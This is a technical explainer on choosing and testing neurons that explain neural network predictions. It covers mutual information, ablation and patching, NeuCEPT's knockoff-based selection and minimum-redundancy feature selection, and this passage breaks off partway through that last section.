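# Choosing the neurons that explain a model's predictions, and testing whether the model uses them

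## What it means for a neuron to explain a prediction

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a prediction by passing numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, its activation, which depends on the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, often explain a prediction by naming a few neurons out of thousands or millions. They are then claiming both that these neurons' activations show how the prediction came about and that the network relied on these neurons to make it. The first claim can be true when the second is false, so the two need different evidence.

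### Why an explanation must select

In the simplest networks a neuron takes the activations of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant (the bias) and puts the sum through a fixed function σ. For neuron j this gives

t_j = σ(b_j + Σ_p w_pj · t_p)

where t_p is the activation of neuron p in the previous layer, w_pj the weight between the two neurons and b_j the bias. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one alone. Training fixes the weights and biases. The activations differ from one input to the next.

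Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. Each layer contains an MLP block, which computes a large number of hidden units from the stream and then uses a matrix called the down projection to convert them back to the stream's size. A neuron is one hidden unit, taken before the down projection. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give a reason for working at this point: the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, whereas the down projection mixes them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron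 as adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation, which depends on the input.

Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers of 12,288 such neurons, or 442,368 in all, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue of them. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 44 million numbers. A list of all these numbers would record the computation accurately but wouldn't explain it. An explanation has to leave out nearly all of them, so its quality depends on the rule for choosing which to keep.

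Researchers disagree about whether single neurons are the right units to select from. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so for some years many researchers preferred to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activations using a longer list of learned features. Recent work has revived the case for neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The selection problem remains with either unit, since there are even more learned features than neurons.

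### Explainability power, non-redundancy and duplication

The names of the two main criteria come from *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022). Its motivating example is a pair of photographs, one of a single fish and one of a shoal, that the image classifier Inception-v3 labels "goldfish". The network may have reached that label by a different process for each photograph. *NeuCEPT* calls the process behind a prediction its mechanism, and treats it as a hidden variable with a few possible values. Explainability power, one of the two criteria, is how far the activations of the selected neurons determine the value of that variable.

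A neuron can contribute a lot to a prediction without having much explainability power. For example, the output neuron for "goldfish" contributes most directly to that label, but its activation is high for both the single fish and the shoal, so it cannot distinguish the two processes.

Non-redundancy requires that the model use the information in the selected neurons, and use it for the prediction in question. Vu and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A clustering algorithm can group the images by digit from the pixels alone, so the input layer, whose activations are the pixels, contains information about the digit. But a network trained to separate odd from even numbers may do so without first recognising the digit. A network may also have learned a pattern that it uses only to predict some other class.

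The name "redundant" is a little unfortunate, because the word more often refers to copies. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) calls two neurons redundant when they have the same output on every input, because either could replace the other if the outgoing weights were adjusted. A better word for this is duplication, which means that two or more neurons carry the same information. A model may use both duplicates and leave a neuron that has no duplicate idle.

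### Information, counted in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a prediction Y with possible values y,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The mutual information between an activation T and the prediction Y is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

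where H(Y | T) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows T. Mutual information is never negative, and it is the same in both directions. Statisticians have long used it to pick out informative variables, and *Learning to Explain* (2018) applies it to the choice of input features that explain a single prediction. The entropy of the neuron alone would be a poor substitute. As Amjad and colleagues point out, an activation may vary a great deal because it follows some feature of the input that has no bearing on the class.

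For a real neuron, Amjad and colleagues sort the activations into a few bins and count how often each bin coincides with each class on held-out data. The resulting number of bits therefore depends on both the network and the data set. Another common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's (2025) survey of the field, *Unboxing the Black Box*, a probe's accuracy on new examples measures how well the activations encode the property. A probe sits outside the network and does not change its computation, and it too measures information.

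A small example makes the quantities concrete. Let A be a fair bit, and let B be an independent bit that is 1 with probability 0.1. The prediction Y is the pair (A, B). Its entropy is the sum of two parts:

H(A) = 1

H(B) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469

H(Y) = 1.469 bits

The network has three neurons: n1 and n2 both equal A, and n3 equals B. Knowing n1 leaves only B uncertain, so n1 carries 1.469 − 0.469 = 1 bit of information about Y, as does n2. Knowing n3 still leaves A uncertain, so n3 carries 1.469 − 1 = 0.469 bits.

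Suppose a researcher can keep two neurons and picks the two with the highest scores, n1 and n2. Together they give only 1 bit, because n2 repeats n1. The pair n1 and n3 gives all 1.469 bits. Ranking neurons one by one can also miss neurons that are informative only together. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a class that is 1 exactly when one of two neurons is 1 and the other is 0 (the "exclusive or"). Each neuron alone may carry 0 bits about the class, although the two together determine it. A sound rule would have to score sets of neurons, and Qwen3-8B has about 98 billion pairs even before counting larger sets.

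A second difficulty is that explainability power, when measured as mutual information with Y, never falls as neurons are added to a set. Each added neuron may be one that the network ignores, so the two criteria can conflict. Keeping all three neurons gives 1.469 bits, the same as n2 and n3 give without n1.

### From information to use

Nothing so far depends on what the network does with its three neurons. Suppose the next layer takes A from n2 and B from n3, and has no connection to n1. Setting n1 to zero then doesn't change the output, but setting n2 to zero makes the first half of the output always 0, so that half carries no information about A and is wrong whenever A is 1. Yet n1 and n2 are equally informative. Their activations are equal on every input, so no probe or measure of information on the undisturbed network could distinguish them.

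The researcher has to look at the connections or intervene. A cheap way of looking is the attribution score, an estimate, usually from gradients, of how much a neuron contributes to an output. In a simple form it compares the neuron's activation v on the input x with its activation on some other input x′, and multiplies the difference by the rate at which the measured output m changes with v:

(v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

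The score of n1 is zero because the output does not change with n1. The method is fast. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate the effect of every component. But the estimates may be inaccurate, because the gradient describes small changes and the step from v(x′) to v(x) may be large.

An intervention does without the estimate. The experimenter overwrites the activation, lets the rest of the network compute as usual and records the new output. What to write in its place is a real choice, and researchers have used mainly these values:

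- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a data set.
- Resampling sets it to the value the neuron takes on another input, drawn at random.
- Patching sets it to the value the neuron takes on another input that the experimenter chose for the purpose.

Mean ablation and resampling are easy to confuse. Mean ablation inserts the average activation once, whereas resampling inserts many different activations and averages their effects (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023, *The Hydra Effect*).

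Patching lets experimenters ask the most precise questions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting selected activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are in English and ask where a landmark is, so any change in the answer comes from activations specific to the landmark. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead locate the model's representation of the language.

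Zero ablation is cruder because zero has no special meaning for most neurons, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats the objection that the choice is arbitrary. A neuron whose activation is 5 on every input carries no information, but later layers may have adapted to that constant, so zeroing the neuron can ruin the output. Mean ablation would replace the 5 with 5 and change nothing. Mean ablation and resampling remove only the information that varies across the inputs that supply the replacement values. This is usually what the experimenter wants, but it means that the choice of inputs partly determines what the experiment can find.

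### Sufficient sets and necessary sets

A set of neurons is sufficient if the behaviour survives when all other candidate neurons are ablated, and necessary if ablating the set destroys the behaviour. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives the first test, and completeness is the share that survives the second. The whole network passes both tests, so passing them means little unless the set is small. However, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that sparser sets tend to reproduce less of the model's behaviour. Researchers seldom claim to have the smallest set that works, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically test only whether the set is sufficient.

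How the model uses the three neurons depends on the wiring. In the first version, the next layer takes A from n2 alone. In a second version, it takes A from the larger of n1 and n2. Both versions take B from n3, and the two networks behave identically on every undisturbed input.

| Neurons kept, third one zeroed | Bits the pair carries about Y | Bits left in the output, A from n2 | Bits left in the output, A from the larger of n1 and n2 |
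|---|---|---|---|
| n1 and n2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n1 and n3 | 1.469 | 0.469 | 1.469 |
| n2 and n3 | 1.469 | 1.469 | 1.469 |

No pair of neurons is more informative than n1 and n3, but in the first network this pair is not sufficient. In the top row, zeroing n3 fixes B at 0, which is its correct value nine times out of ten, so the output still agrees with the original on 90% of inputs. However, only 68% of the information, measured in bits, remains. The effect of zeroing n3 therefore looks smaller when an experimenter reports accuracy than when they report information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the metric, the replacement value, and the reference inputs among the choices that affect such results and that authors often leave implicit.

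In the second network, zeroing either n1 or n2 alone does not change the output, because the other neuron still supplies A. Zeroing both destroys the information about A and leaves the 0.469 bits about B. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the network uses both, because each duplicates the other. The result for a single neuron also depends on the intervention. If the researcher resamples n1 instead of zeroing it, the larger of the two neurons becomes 1 whenever A is 0 and the random draw is 1, which makes the output wrong. This happens on a quarter of all trials and reduces the output's information about A from 1 bit to 0.311 bits.

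The result of patching n1 depends on the direction of the patch. If the value of n1 from an input with A = 0 is inserted into a run with A = 1, the output stays the same, but the reverse patch flips the output. Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate. Testing whether a neuron is enough to restore a behaviour identifies both n1 and n2, while testing whether the behaviour breaks without it identifies neither. These results would be reversed if the network took the smaller of the two activations (an AND gate). *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives a related result for an idealised network, where different quantities govern the effects of patching and ablating a component, and neither limits the other without further assumptions.

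Trained language models behave like this, at least in part. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of single attention layers (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) in a model of 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this effect was strongest, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost score. These experiments were on whole layers. For neurons, Shone and Dunlap report that many usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong.

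Some of this compensation cannot be detected before the ablation. In a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, the output is the sum of a main component and a backup. The backup stays at 0 while the main component has its normal value, and supplies the missing value if the main component is set to zero. Because the backup never varies in the undisturbed network, its entropy is 0, and so is its mutual information with any other variable. Selection by mutual information would therefore leave it out, even though it is the reason the ablation shows no effect.

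A visible effect can also be misleading. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching can change a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. Resampling n1 has a similar flaw on a small scale. Each value it inserts is one that n1 really takes, but n1 = 1 with n2 = 0 never occurs in the undisturbed network, so part of the measured damage is the network's response to that combination.

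The same three questions therefore apply to each of the eight cases below, which range from small image classifiers to language models of 2026. How did the researchers choose the neurons? How did they test whether the model uses them? What did that test leave open?

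## NeuCEPT: choosing neurons by their information about the output

NeuCEPT examines one class of predictions at a time. Vu and colleagues take a trained image classifier, collect inputs from the class and record the activations in chosen layers. A statistical procedure then selects the "critical" neurons in each layer, and a clustering algorithm groups the inputs using only those neurons' activations. Each cluster is supposed to correspond to one mechanism.

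The variable C represents the mechanism, for example with C = 0 for a single goldfish and C = 1 for a shoal. A set S of neurons has full explainability power if its activations Z(S) determine C, so that H(C | Z(S)) = 0. Because C is not observed, NeuCEPT cannot maximise explainability power directly, so it looks for neurons that are informative about the output instead.

A small example shows why that might work. Suppose neuron a is active only for single fish, neuron b is active only for shoals, and the score for "goldfish" is a + b. The score alone doesn't show which process produced it. But computing the score on every image requires both a and b, so a search for full information about the score finds both neurons, and their values show C. One layer later, only the sum remains, and the two processes can't be distinguished. Whether the method can find a mechanism therefore depends on the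 layer.

### The objective and the Markov blanket

Let Z_l be the activations of all neurons in layer l, and let Y be the score for the class, which is the activation of one output neuron. The layers form a chain from the input Z_0 to the output Z_L. NeuCEPT's objective runs backwards along this chain. In each layer it asks for

S_l = the set S that maximises I(Z_l(S) ; Z_{l+1}(S_{l+1}))

subject to a limit on the complexity of S. In the last hidden layer the target is Y itself. One layer earlier the target is the activations of the neurons just selected, and so on down to the input. Without the limit, the whole layer would always be a solution.

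The Markov blanket gives the objective a natural answer. The blanket of a variable T in layer l, written M_l(T), is the smallest set of neurons such that, for someone who knows their activations, the rest of the layer gives no further information about T. (Statisticians also call this smallest set the Markov boundary.) Since the blanket has all the information that the layer has about T, it reaches the maximum, provided that the complexity limit admits it. The chain of objectives then becomes a chain of blankets:

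S_{L−1} = M_{L−1}(Y), and S_{l−1} = M_{l−1}(Z_l(S_l)) for the earlier layers

Computing this chain exactly is impractical. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Each step would also require the joint distribution of many activations, which no realistic sample of images is large enough to estimate.

### One layer at a time

As a shortcut, NeuCEPT drops the chain and searches each layer separately for the blanket of the single number Y. Vu and colleagues justify this by proving that M_l(Y) ⊆ S_l for every layer l, so each neuron in the output's blanket also belongs to the chain's solution.

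The proof is short for an input layer and one hidden layer. S_1 determines Y, because S_1 is the blanket of Y and the hidden layer determines Y. S_0 determines the activations of S_1 for the same reason. So S_0 determines Y, and it must contain M_0(Y), the unique smallest set that does. The same argument repeats with more layers.

The two sets can differ. Suppose a and b are independent activations in one layer, the next layer computes u = a − b and v = b, and the output is Y = u + v. The chain selects both a and b, because Y depends on u and v, which together depend on a and b. But Y = (a − b) + b = a, so the output's blanket in the first layer contains only a. The shortcut arguably gives the better answer here, since changing b alters the next layer but not the output.

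As a corollary, a bound on the error rate for M_l(Y) also holds for S_l. Suppose a procedure estimates M_l(Y), the output's blanket in layer l, and on average over repeated samples, at most a fraction q of the neurons it returns lie outside M_l(Y). Since S_l contains M_l(Y), on average at most a fraction q lie outside S_l. The procedure's precision is therefore at least 1 − q for both sets, so NeuCEPT only needs a procedure that controls precision on the easier problem of estimating M_l(Y).

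### Model-X knockoffs

NeuCEPT uses a procedure that Candès, Fan and colleagues introduced in *Panning for Gold* (2016). They developed it for studies with many candidate causes and applied it to 377,749 genetic variants that might affect Crohn's disease. In NeuCEPT the candidates X_1, …, X_p are the activations of the p neurons in a layer. A neuron is "null" if Y is independent of its activation given the activations of all the other neurons in the layer. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of nulls among the selected neurons, at or below a level q that the researcher chooses.

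First the researcher generates an artificial partner for every neuron, called its knockoff, without looking at Y. The joint distribution of all 2p variables must stay the same if any of the neurons trade places with their knockoffs. A knockoff therefore has the same correlations with the other neurons as the original has, but gives no information about Y beyond what the real activations already give. For a single neuron with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a valid knockoff is

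X̃ = (1 − s)·X + √(2s − s²)·ε

where ε is independent noise with the same distribution as X, and s lies between 0 and 1. The variance is (1 − s)² + 2s − s² = 1, as it should be. Setting s = 1 gives pure noise and s = 0 gives an exact copy. The closer a knockoff is to its original, the harder it is to tell them apart in the next step, so researchers want s to be as large as the correlations between neurons allow.

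Next the researcher fits a model that predicts Y from all 2p variables together. A common choice is the lasso, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The statistic for neuron j is the difference in importance between the neuron and its knockoff:

W_j = |coefficient of X_j| − |coefficient of X̃_j|

For a null neuron the original and the knockoff are interchangeable. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs of the null W_j are like independent tosses of a fair coin. About as many nulls should therefore have W_j at or above some value t as have W_j at or below −t. The researcher can't see which neurons are null, but can count everything at or below −t and use that count as an estimate, if anything too high, of the number of nulls at or above t. The procedure picks the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of nulls is acceptable,

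τ = min { t > 0 : (1 + #{j : W_j ≤ −t}) / #{j : W_j ≥ t} ≤ q }

and selects every neuron with W_j ≥ τ.

In an example with 20 neurons and q = 0.2, ten neurons have W_j of 0.7 or more, four have 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other six have −0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. At t = 0.4, two values are at or below −0.4 and eleven are at or above 0.4, so the ratio is (1 + 2)/11 = 0.27, which exceeds q. Lower values of t give higher ratios. At t = 0.5 the ratio is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.5 and the procedure selects the ten neurons with W_j of at least 0.7.

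Vu and colleagues print the formula with W_j ≤ t in the numerator, but *Panning for Gold* and Ren and Barber's *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) both have −t. Without the minus sign, a larger t can only raise the numerator and lower the denominator, so the ratio is lowest at the smallest t, and the rule selects either every neuron with a positive W_j or none at all. In the example it selects none, because even at t = 0.1 the ratio is 8/14.

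A published result also shows that the minus sign is needed. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to 512 learned features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and selected 129 of them at q = 0.1 with the correct formula. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive. Without the minus sign, the ratio could not have fallen below 181/332, or about 0.55, which is above 0.1, so the procedure would have selected nothing. Since NeuCEPT does return modest sets of neurons, the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the experiments.

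### How much the guarantee is worth

A precision guarantee limits false inclusions but not omissions. If the blanket contains 500 neurons, a procedure that returns ten of them has perfect precision but misses 98% of the blanket. Selecting no neurons also satisfies the guarantee.

This matters in the last hidden layer, where Y is usually a weighted sum of the activations. If no activation there can be worked out from the others, every neuron with a nonzero weight belongs to the blanket, however small the weight. Candès and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. Trained weights are seldom exactly zero, so the true blanket may be almost the whole layer. In that case, any selection from the layer, even a random one, has a false discovery rate near zero, so the guarantee barely restricts which neurons are selected. The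 selection stays small because neurons with weak effects fail to reach τ. Whether a neuron reaches τ depends on the sample size and the fitted model as much as on the network.

The added 1 in the numerator also means that the ratio cannot be q or less unless at least 1/q neurons reach the threshold. NeuCEPT takes a separate precision setting for each layer. At a precision of 0.9, this rule selects at least ten neurons or none, and at 0.98 it selects at least fifty or none. A layer in which exactly 30 neurons stand out could yield all 30 at the first setting and none at the second.

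Knockoffs also contain random noise, so two runs on the same data may select different variables. In the Crohn's disease study, Candès and colleagues selected 18 groups of genetic variants on average over ten runs. Of the 38 groups that appeared at least once, only five appeared every time. Vu and colleagues ran the knockoff step 50 times, which should reduce the variation. But according to Ren and Barber, if researchers keep the variables that the runs select most often, it appears impossible to prove a bound on the false discovery rate of the result. They propose weighted frequencies instead, in which a run counts for less if it selected many variables, and prove that this version controls the rate.

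Finally, the coin-toss argument requires knockoffs drawn from the right distribution, and the distribution of activations can be hard to model. After a ReLU, many activations are exactly zero on a large share of inputs, which never happens with a normal distribution. The procedure did tolerate some error in simulations by Candès and colleagues. They built knockoffs from covariance estimates that were almost 100% off, and the false discovery rate stayed below its 10% target, though the procedure lost about a fifth of its power to find real effects. But the variables in those simulations were normal, and only the covariance estimates were wrong.

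### When observing is as good as intervening

There is a good argument that the blanket satisfies non-redundancy, even though finding it involves no intervention on the network. The output Y is an exact function of the activations in a layer. If every combination of activations can occur, a neuron is null exactly when changing its activation, with the others held fixed, never changes Y. The blanket therefore contains only neurons whose activations can affect Y.

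The argument holds only if Y is the network's own output. The Pythia-70M study used the sentiment labels that people had given to film reviews, so the language model may not use a selected feature. Enkhbayar accepts that the association does not establish causal importance. The argument applies better to NeuCEPT, which uses the classifier's score as Y.

The argument also needs the assumption about combinations, which is problematic for neural networks. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) gives the standard result that a variable has a unique blanket if the distribution satisfies the intersection property, which holds whenever the density is positive everywhere. Vu and colleagues follow common practice in assuming a unique blanket, and the theorem depends on it. If several smallest sets determine Y, the chain and the shortcut may find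 different ones, and neither set needs to contain the other.

The simplest way for uniqueness to fail is for two neurons to be duplicates. In the earlier example with three neurons, n1 and n2 had equal activations on every input, so {n1, n3} and {n2, n3} were both blankets of the output. Neither n1 nor n2 adds information about the output once the other is known, so both are null.

Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, study this situation in general and prove that the variables that are not null are exactly those that lie in every blanket. In one of their simulations, the outcome takes its value from X_1 with probability 0.8, from X_2 with probability 0.1 and from X_3 with probability 0.1, and a fourth variable, X_4, is a copy of X_2. Only X_1 and X_3 lie in every blanket, so X_2 and X_4 both count as null, although the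 outcome depends on the value they share.

Knockoffs handle exact duplicates badly for another reason. In the construction for normal variables, each neuron has its own value of s, and the covariances limit its size. For two exact duplicates, the limit is s = 0. Their knockoffs are then identical to the originals, so W_j is 0 for both and the procedure can never select either. The simplest version of the construction gives all neurons the same s, equal to the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. That eigenvalue is 0 whenever one neuron is a weighted sum of others. A single pair of duplicates in the layer would therefore make every knockoff an exact copy, and the procedure would select nothing.

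Near-duplicates are more common than exact ones and cause a milder form of the same problem. Candès and colleagues found them in the genetic data, where neighbouring variants are often almost interchangeable. They sorted the variants into clusters and tested one representative of each, which reduced 377,749 variants to 71,145. Clustering would also suit neurons, but the explanation would then consist of groups of neurons, without showing which member of each group the network uses.

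Other exact relationships between variables have the same effect as duplication. In an example from *Panning for Gold*, X_1 and X_2 are independent normal variables, X_3 = X_1 − X_2, and the outcome depends only on X_1 + X_2. Any two of the three variables give all the available information, so there are three blankets. Each variable can be calculated from the other two, so all three are null, and any variable selected is a false discovery. Candès and colleagues regard such cases as pathological, and note that adding a little independent noise to X_3 removes the problem. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) covers a more ordinary case, in which the variables are shares of a total. The shares always add up to 1, so the usual condition for a unique blanket fails.

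These cases are hard to dismiss in a neural network. An ordinary classifier adds no noise at prediction time, so all the activations in a layer are exact functions of the same image. If the layer has more neurons than there are independent ways for the images to vary, it may be possible to calculate some activations from others. A neuron is null if the rest of the layer determines its activation. Jiang and colleagues find that the intersection property generally fails for embeddings, the lists of numbers by which models represent words, because there are far more words than dimensions. Their result is only an analogy, since it concerns geometric relations between word vectors, not activations across inputs, but the cause is similar.

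In the extreme case, a neuron has a different activation on every image in a finite collection. Its activation then identifies the image, and therefore the network's score, so the neuron is a Markov blanket by itself, whatever it responds to and whether or not the network uses it. The regression in the knockoff step avoids this absurd result because a neuron's information counts only if the regression can use it. But the selection then depends on the kind of regression as well as on the network.

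Wang and Wang also prove that if a variable lies in some but not all blankets of the outcome, no measure of its causal strength that uses only the observed distribution can satisfy four modest requirements. One of these is that a tiny change in the distribution should not cause a jump in the measure. Someone studying a neural network can go beyond the observed distribution by changing the activation and observing the effect, which a geneticist may not be able to do.

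### Prior-knowledge training

NeuCEPT clusters the inputs without using labels. To check whether the clusters correspond to mechanisms, Vu and colleagues try to create a network whose mechanisms are already known, using what they call prior-knowledge training. They first train a network on detailed labels and then retrain it on coarse ones. With MNIST, the detailed labels are the ten digits and the coarse ones are "even" and "odd". With CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the coarse labels are "animal" and "object". They expect the retrained network to still recognise a 4 as a 4 before answering "even". If it does, the critical neurons for "even" should separate the images by digit.

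They score the clusters by their entropy. Let D be the detailed label and K the cluster to which an image belongs. The score is the conditional entropy

H(D | K) = Σ_k p(k) · H(D | K = k)

or the uncertainty about the digit that the cluster leaves. Lower is better. With five equally common even digits, clusters that have nothing to do with the digit leave log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and clusters that each contain a single digit leave 0. A clustering that isolates the 0s and the 6s but puts the 2s, 4s and 8s together would score 3/5 × log₂ 3 = 0.95 bits. For the six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 the starting point is 2.58 bits, and for the four kinds of object it is 2. The number of clusters has to be the same in any comparison, because a clustering that gives every image its own cluster also scores 0.

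The paper compared NeuCEPT with four baselines that choose neurons by attribution. NeuCEPT consistently detected the distinctions that the first round of training had put into the networks. An attribution method may do worse on this test even if it correctly identifies the neurons that contribute most to the score for "even", since some of those neurons may respond in the same way to all even digits.

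The weak point is the assumption that the retrained network still uses the digit. A low score proves only that the selected activations contain information about the digit. Retraining on "even" and "odd" rewards the network for getting the parity right, not for forgetting the digits. The network could learn to compute parity more directly in some neurons while others still distinguish a 4 from an 8 without affecting the output. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Vu and colleagues also froze part of the network, so those weights remained as they were after training on the ten classes. Their objection to clustering MNIST images by pixels also applies to neurons left over from an earlier task.

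The knockoff step doesn't use the digit labels. It selects neurons that help to predict the network's own score for "even", so a neuron the network doesn't use at all is unlikely to be selected. But a neuron that distinguishes 4s will help to predict the score if the network is more confident about 4s than about other even digits, and it can do this through duplication or correlation without affecting the output. Ablating the neurons that distinguish one digit would test this directly. If the network recognises 4s as a step towards answering "even", ablating the neurons for 4 should make its answers worse on 4s but have little effect on 0s and 2s.

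Later work removes the retraining, but the underlying problem remains. *Explainable AI for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) applied NeuCEPT's selection step to a network with four hidden layers, trained from the start only to separate benign from malicious internet traffic. It kept the ten neurons with the highest impact in each layer, compressed their activations to two dimensions and clustered them. In the fourth layer, the clusters matched the type of attack with an adjusted Rand index of 0.52, where 0 is expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Some attacks split into two clusters, which lowered the index.

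So a network can separate subtypes it was not trained to separate. But the separation could come from the input, as it does with MNIST's pixels, because different attacks also differ in the 78 traffic measurements the network receives. The study did not compare its clusters with clusters made directly from those measurements. It also did not intervene on the neurons to test whether the network relies on the separation.

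### Adding noise to the other neurons

In NeuCEPT's main causal test, Vu and colleagues do the reverse of ablating the selected neurons. They add noise to a layer while protecting those neurons from it, and check how well the predictions hold up. They conclude that the selected neurons strongly influence the predictions.

This is a test of sufficiency. It cannot show that the protected neurons are necessary, because other neurons with the same information might have worked just as well. It also cannot detect redundancy in the selection. Protecting an idle neuron from noise does no harm, so adding idle neurons would not make the selection fail. To show that the network needs the selected neurons, the experimenter would have to disturb those and leave the rest alone.

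Noise can also disturb a model less than ablation does, because part of the original signal remains if the noise is added to an activation instead of replacing it. When the activation and the noise are independent, normal and equal in variance, the noisy value still carries ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits of information about the original. A hundred duplicates, each with its own noise, together carry ½ log₂ 101 = 3.3 bits. So in a layer with many duplicates, the unprotected neurons may still supply much of the information.

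### Goldfish and chest X-rays

The case studies have no detailed labels for checking the clusters. For "goldfish" in Inception-v3, Vu and colleagues point to neuron 322 and to activation patterns shared by groups of goldfish pictures. They use examples like this to argue that a neuron with a high attribution score isn't necessarily good at distinguishing mechanisms. This is a sound argument about explainability power, and a neuron that separates two kinds of goldfish picture is worth knowing about. But pictures of one fish differ in obvious ways from pictures of many, so plenty of neurons in an image classifier will respond differently to them, whether or not the network uses that difference. Showing that neuron 322 belongs to the mechanism would require replacing its activation on one kind of picture with its activation on the other, and finding a change in the goldfish score or in the neurons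 that feed into it.

The other case, which has a practical use, involves CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Over all 2,978 images in its "pneumonia" class, 60.6% of the predictions were correct. NeuCEPT's clustering isolated a group of 150 images for which only 55 predictions (36.7%) were correct. A random group of that size would have about 91 correct predictions, give or take 6, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for a search through several clusters. Vu and colleagues then examined CheXNet's explanations for individual images and found that the false alarms generally relied on features outside the lungs.

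A hospital could send such predictions to a radiologist for a second look, whether or not the cluster is a mechanism in the strict sense. The gain would be limited, since the group contains 95 of roughly 1,170 false alarms, or about 8%. Repairing the network would require knowing whether the selected neurons cause the false alarms. They may only respond to a visible trait that the 150 X-rays share, such as a marker at the edge of the film, while other neurons produce the false alarms. Ablating the neurons that set the group apart would help to test this, because the false alarms should become less frequent if those neurons are responsible.

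## Cumulative ablation: what each added neuron contributes

NeuCEPT's objective defines a whole set of neurons at once. A researcher can also build the set one neuron at a time and measure what each addition contributes. Later neurons may only repeat information the set already contains, or add information that the network doesn't use.

### The gain from one more neuron

The chain rule for mutual information divides the information in a set among its members. For neurons with activations T_1, …, T_k,

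I(T_1, …, T_k ; Y) = I(T_1 ; Y) + I(T_2 ; Y | T_1) + … + I(T_k ; Y | T_1, …, T_{k−1})

Each term is the number of bits that a neuron adds given the activations of the neurons before it. No term is negative, so the total can't fall. In the earlier example, n1 and n2 both equal A and n3 equals B. Adding them in the order n1, n3, n2 gives 1 + 0.469 + 0 = 1.469 bits.

The gain for n2 is zero only because n1 came before it. In the order n2, n3, n1, the gain for n1 would be zero instead. Shapley values, covered in a later section, avoid this dependence on order by averaging over all orders. The network may also still need a neuron whose gain is zero, as it does in the version that takes A from n2 alone.

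The later terms soon become impossible to estimate. Fourteen on-or-off neurons have 16,384 possible combinations. If the neurons were noise, about half the images in a collection of 12,000 would have a combination that no other image shared. Each of those combinations would seem to determine the class perfectly, so the estimated information would be high even though the true information was zero.

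### Minimum redundancy, maximum relevance

Statisticians face the same problem when they choose variables for a classifier. Peng, Long and Ding (2005), in *Feature selection based on mutual information*, proposed a score that needs only pairs of variables, called minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance. If S is the set selected so far, the next neuron is the one with the highest value of

score(j) = I(T_j ; Y) − (1/|S|) · Σ_{s in S} I(T_j ; T_s)

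The first term is the neuron's own information about Y, and the second is its average overlap with the neurons in S, which is what "redundancy" means here. The score doesn't depend on whether the network uses the neuron.

In the example, n1 and n2 tie for first place with 1 bit each. Suppose the researcher takes n1. Then n2 scores 1 − 1 = 0 and n3 scores 0.469 − 0 = 0.469, so the researcher takes n3 next, and n1 and n3 together have all the information. A simple ranking would have taken n2 as the second neuron.

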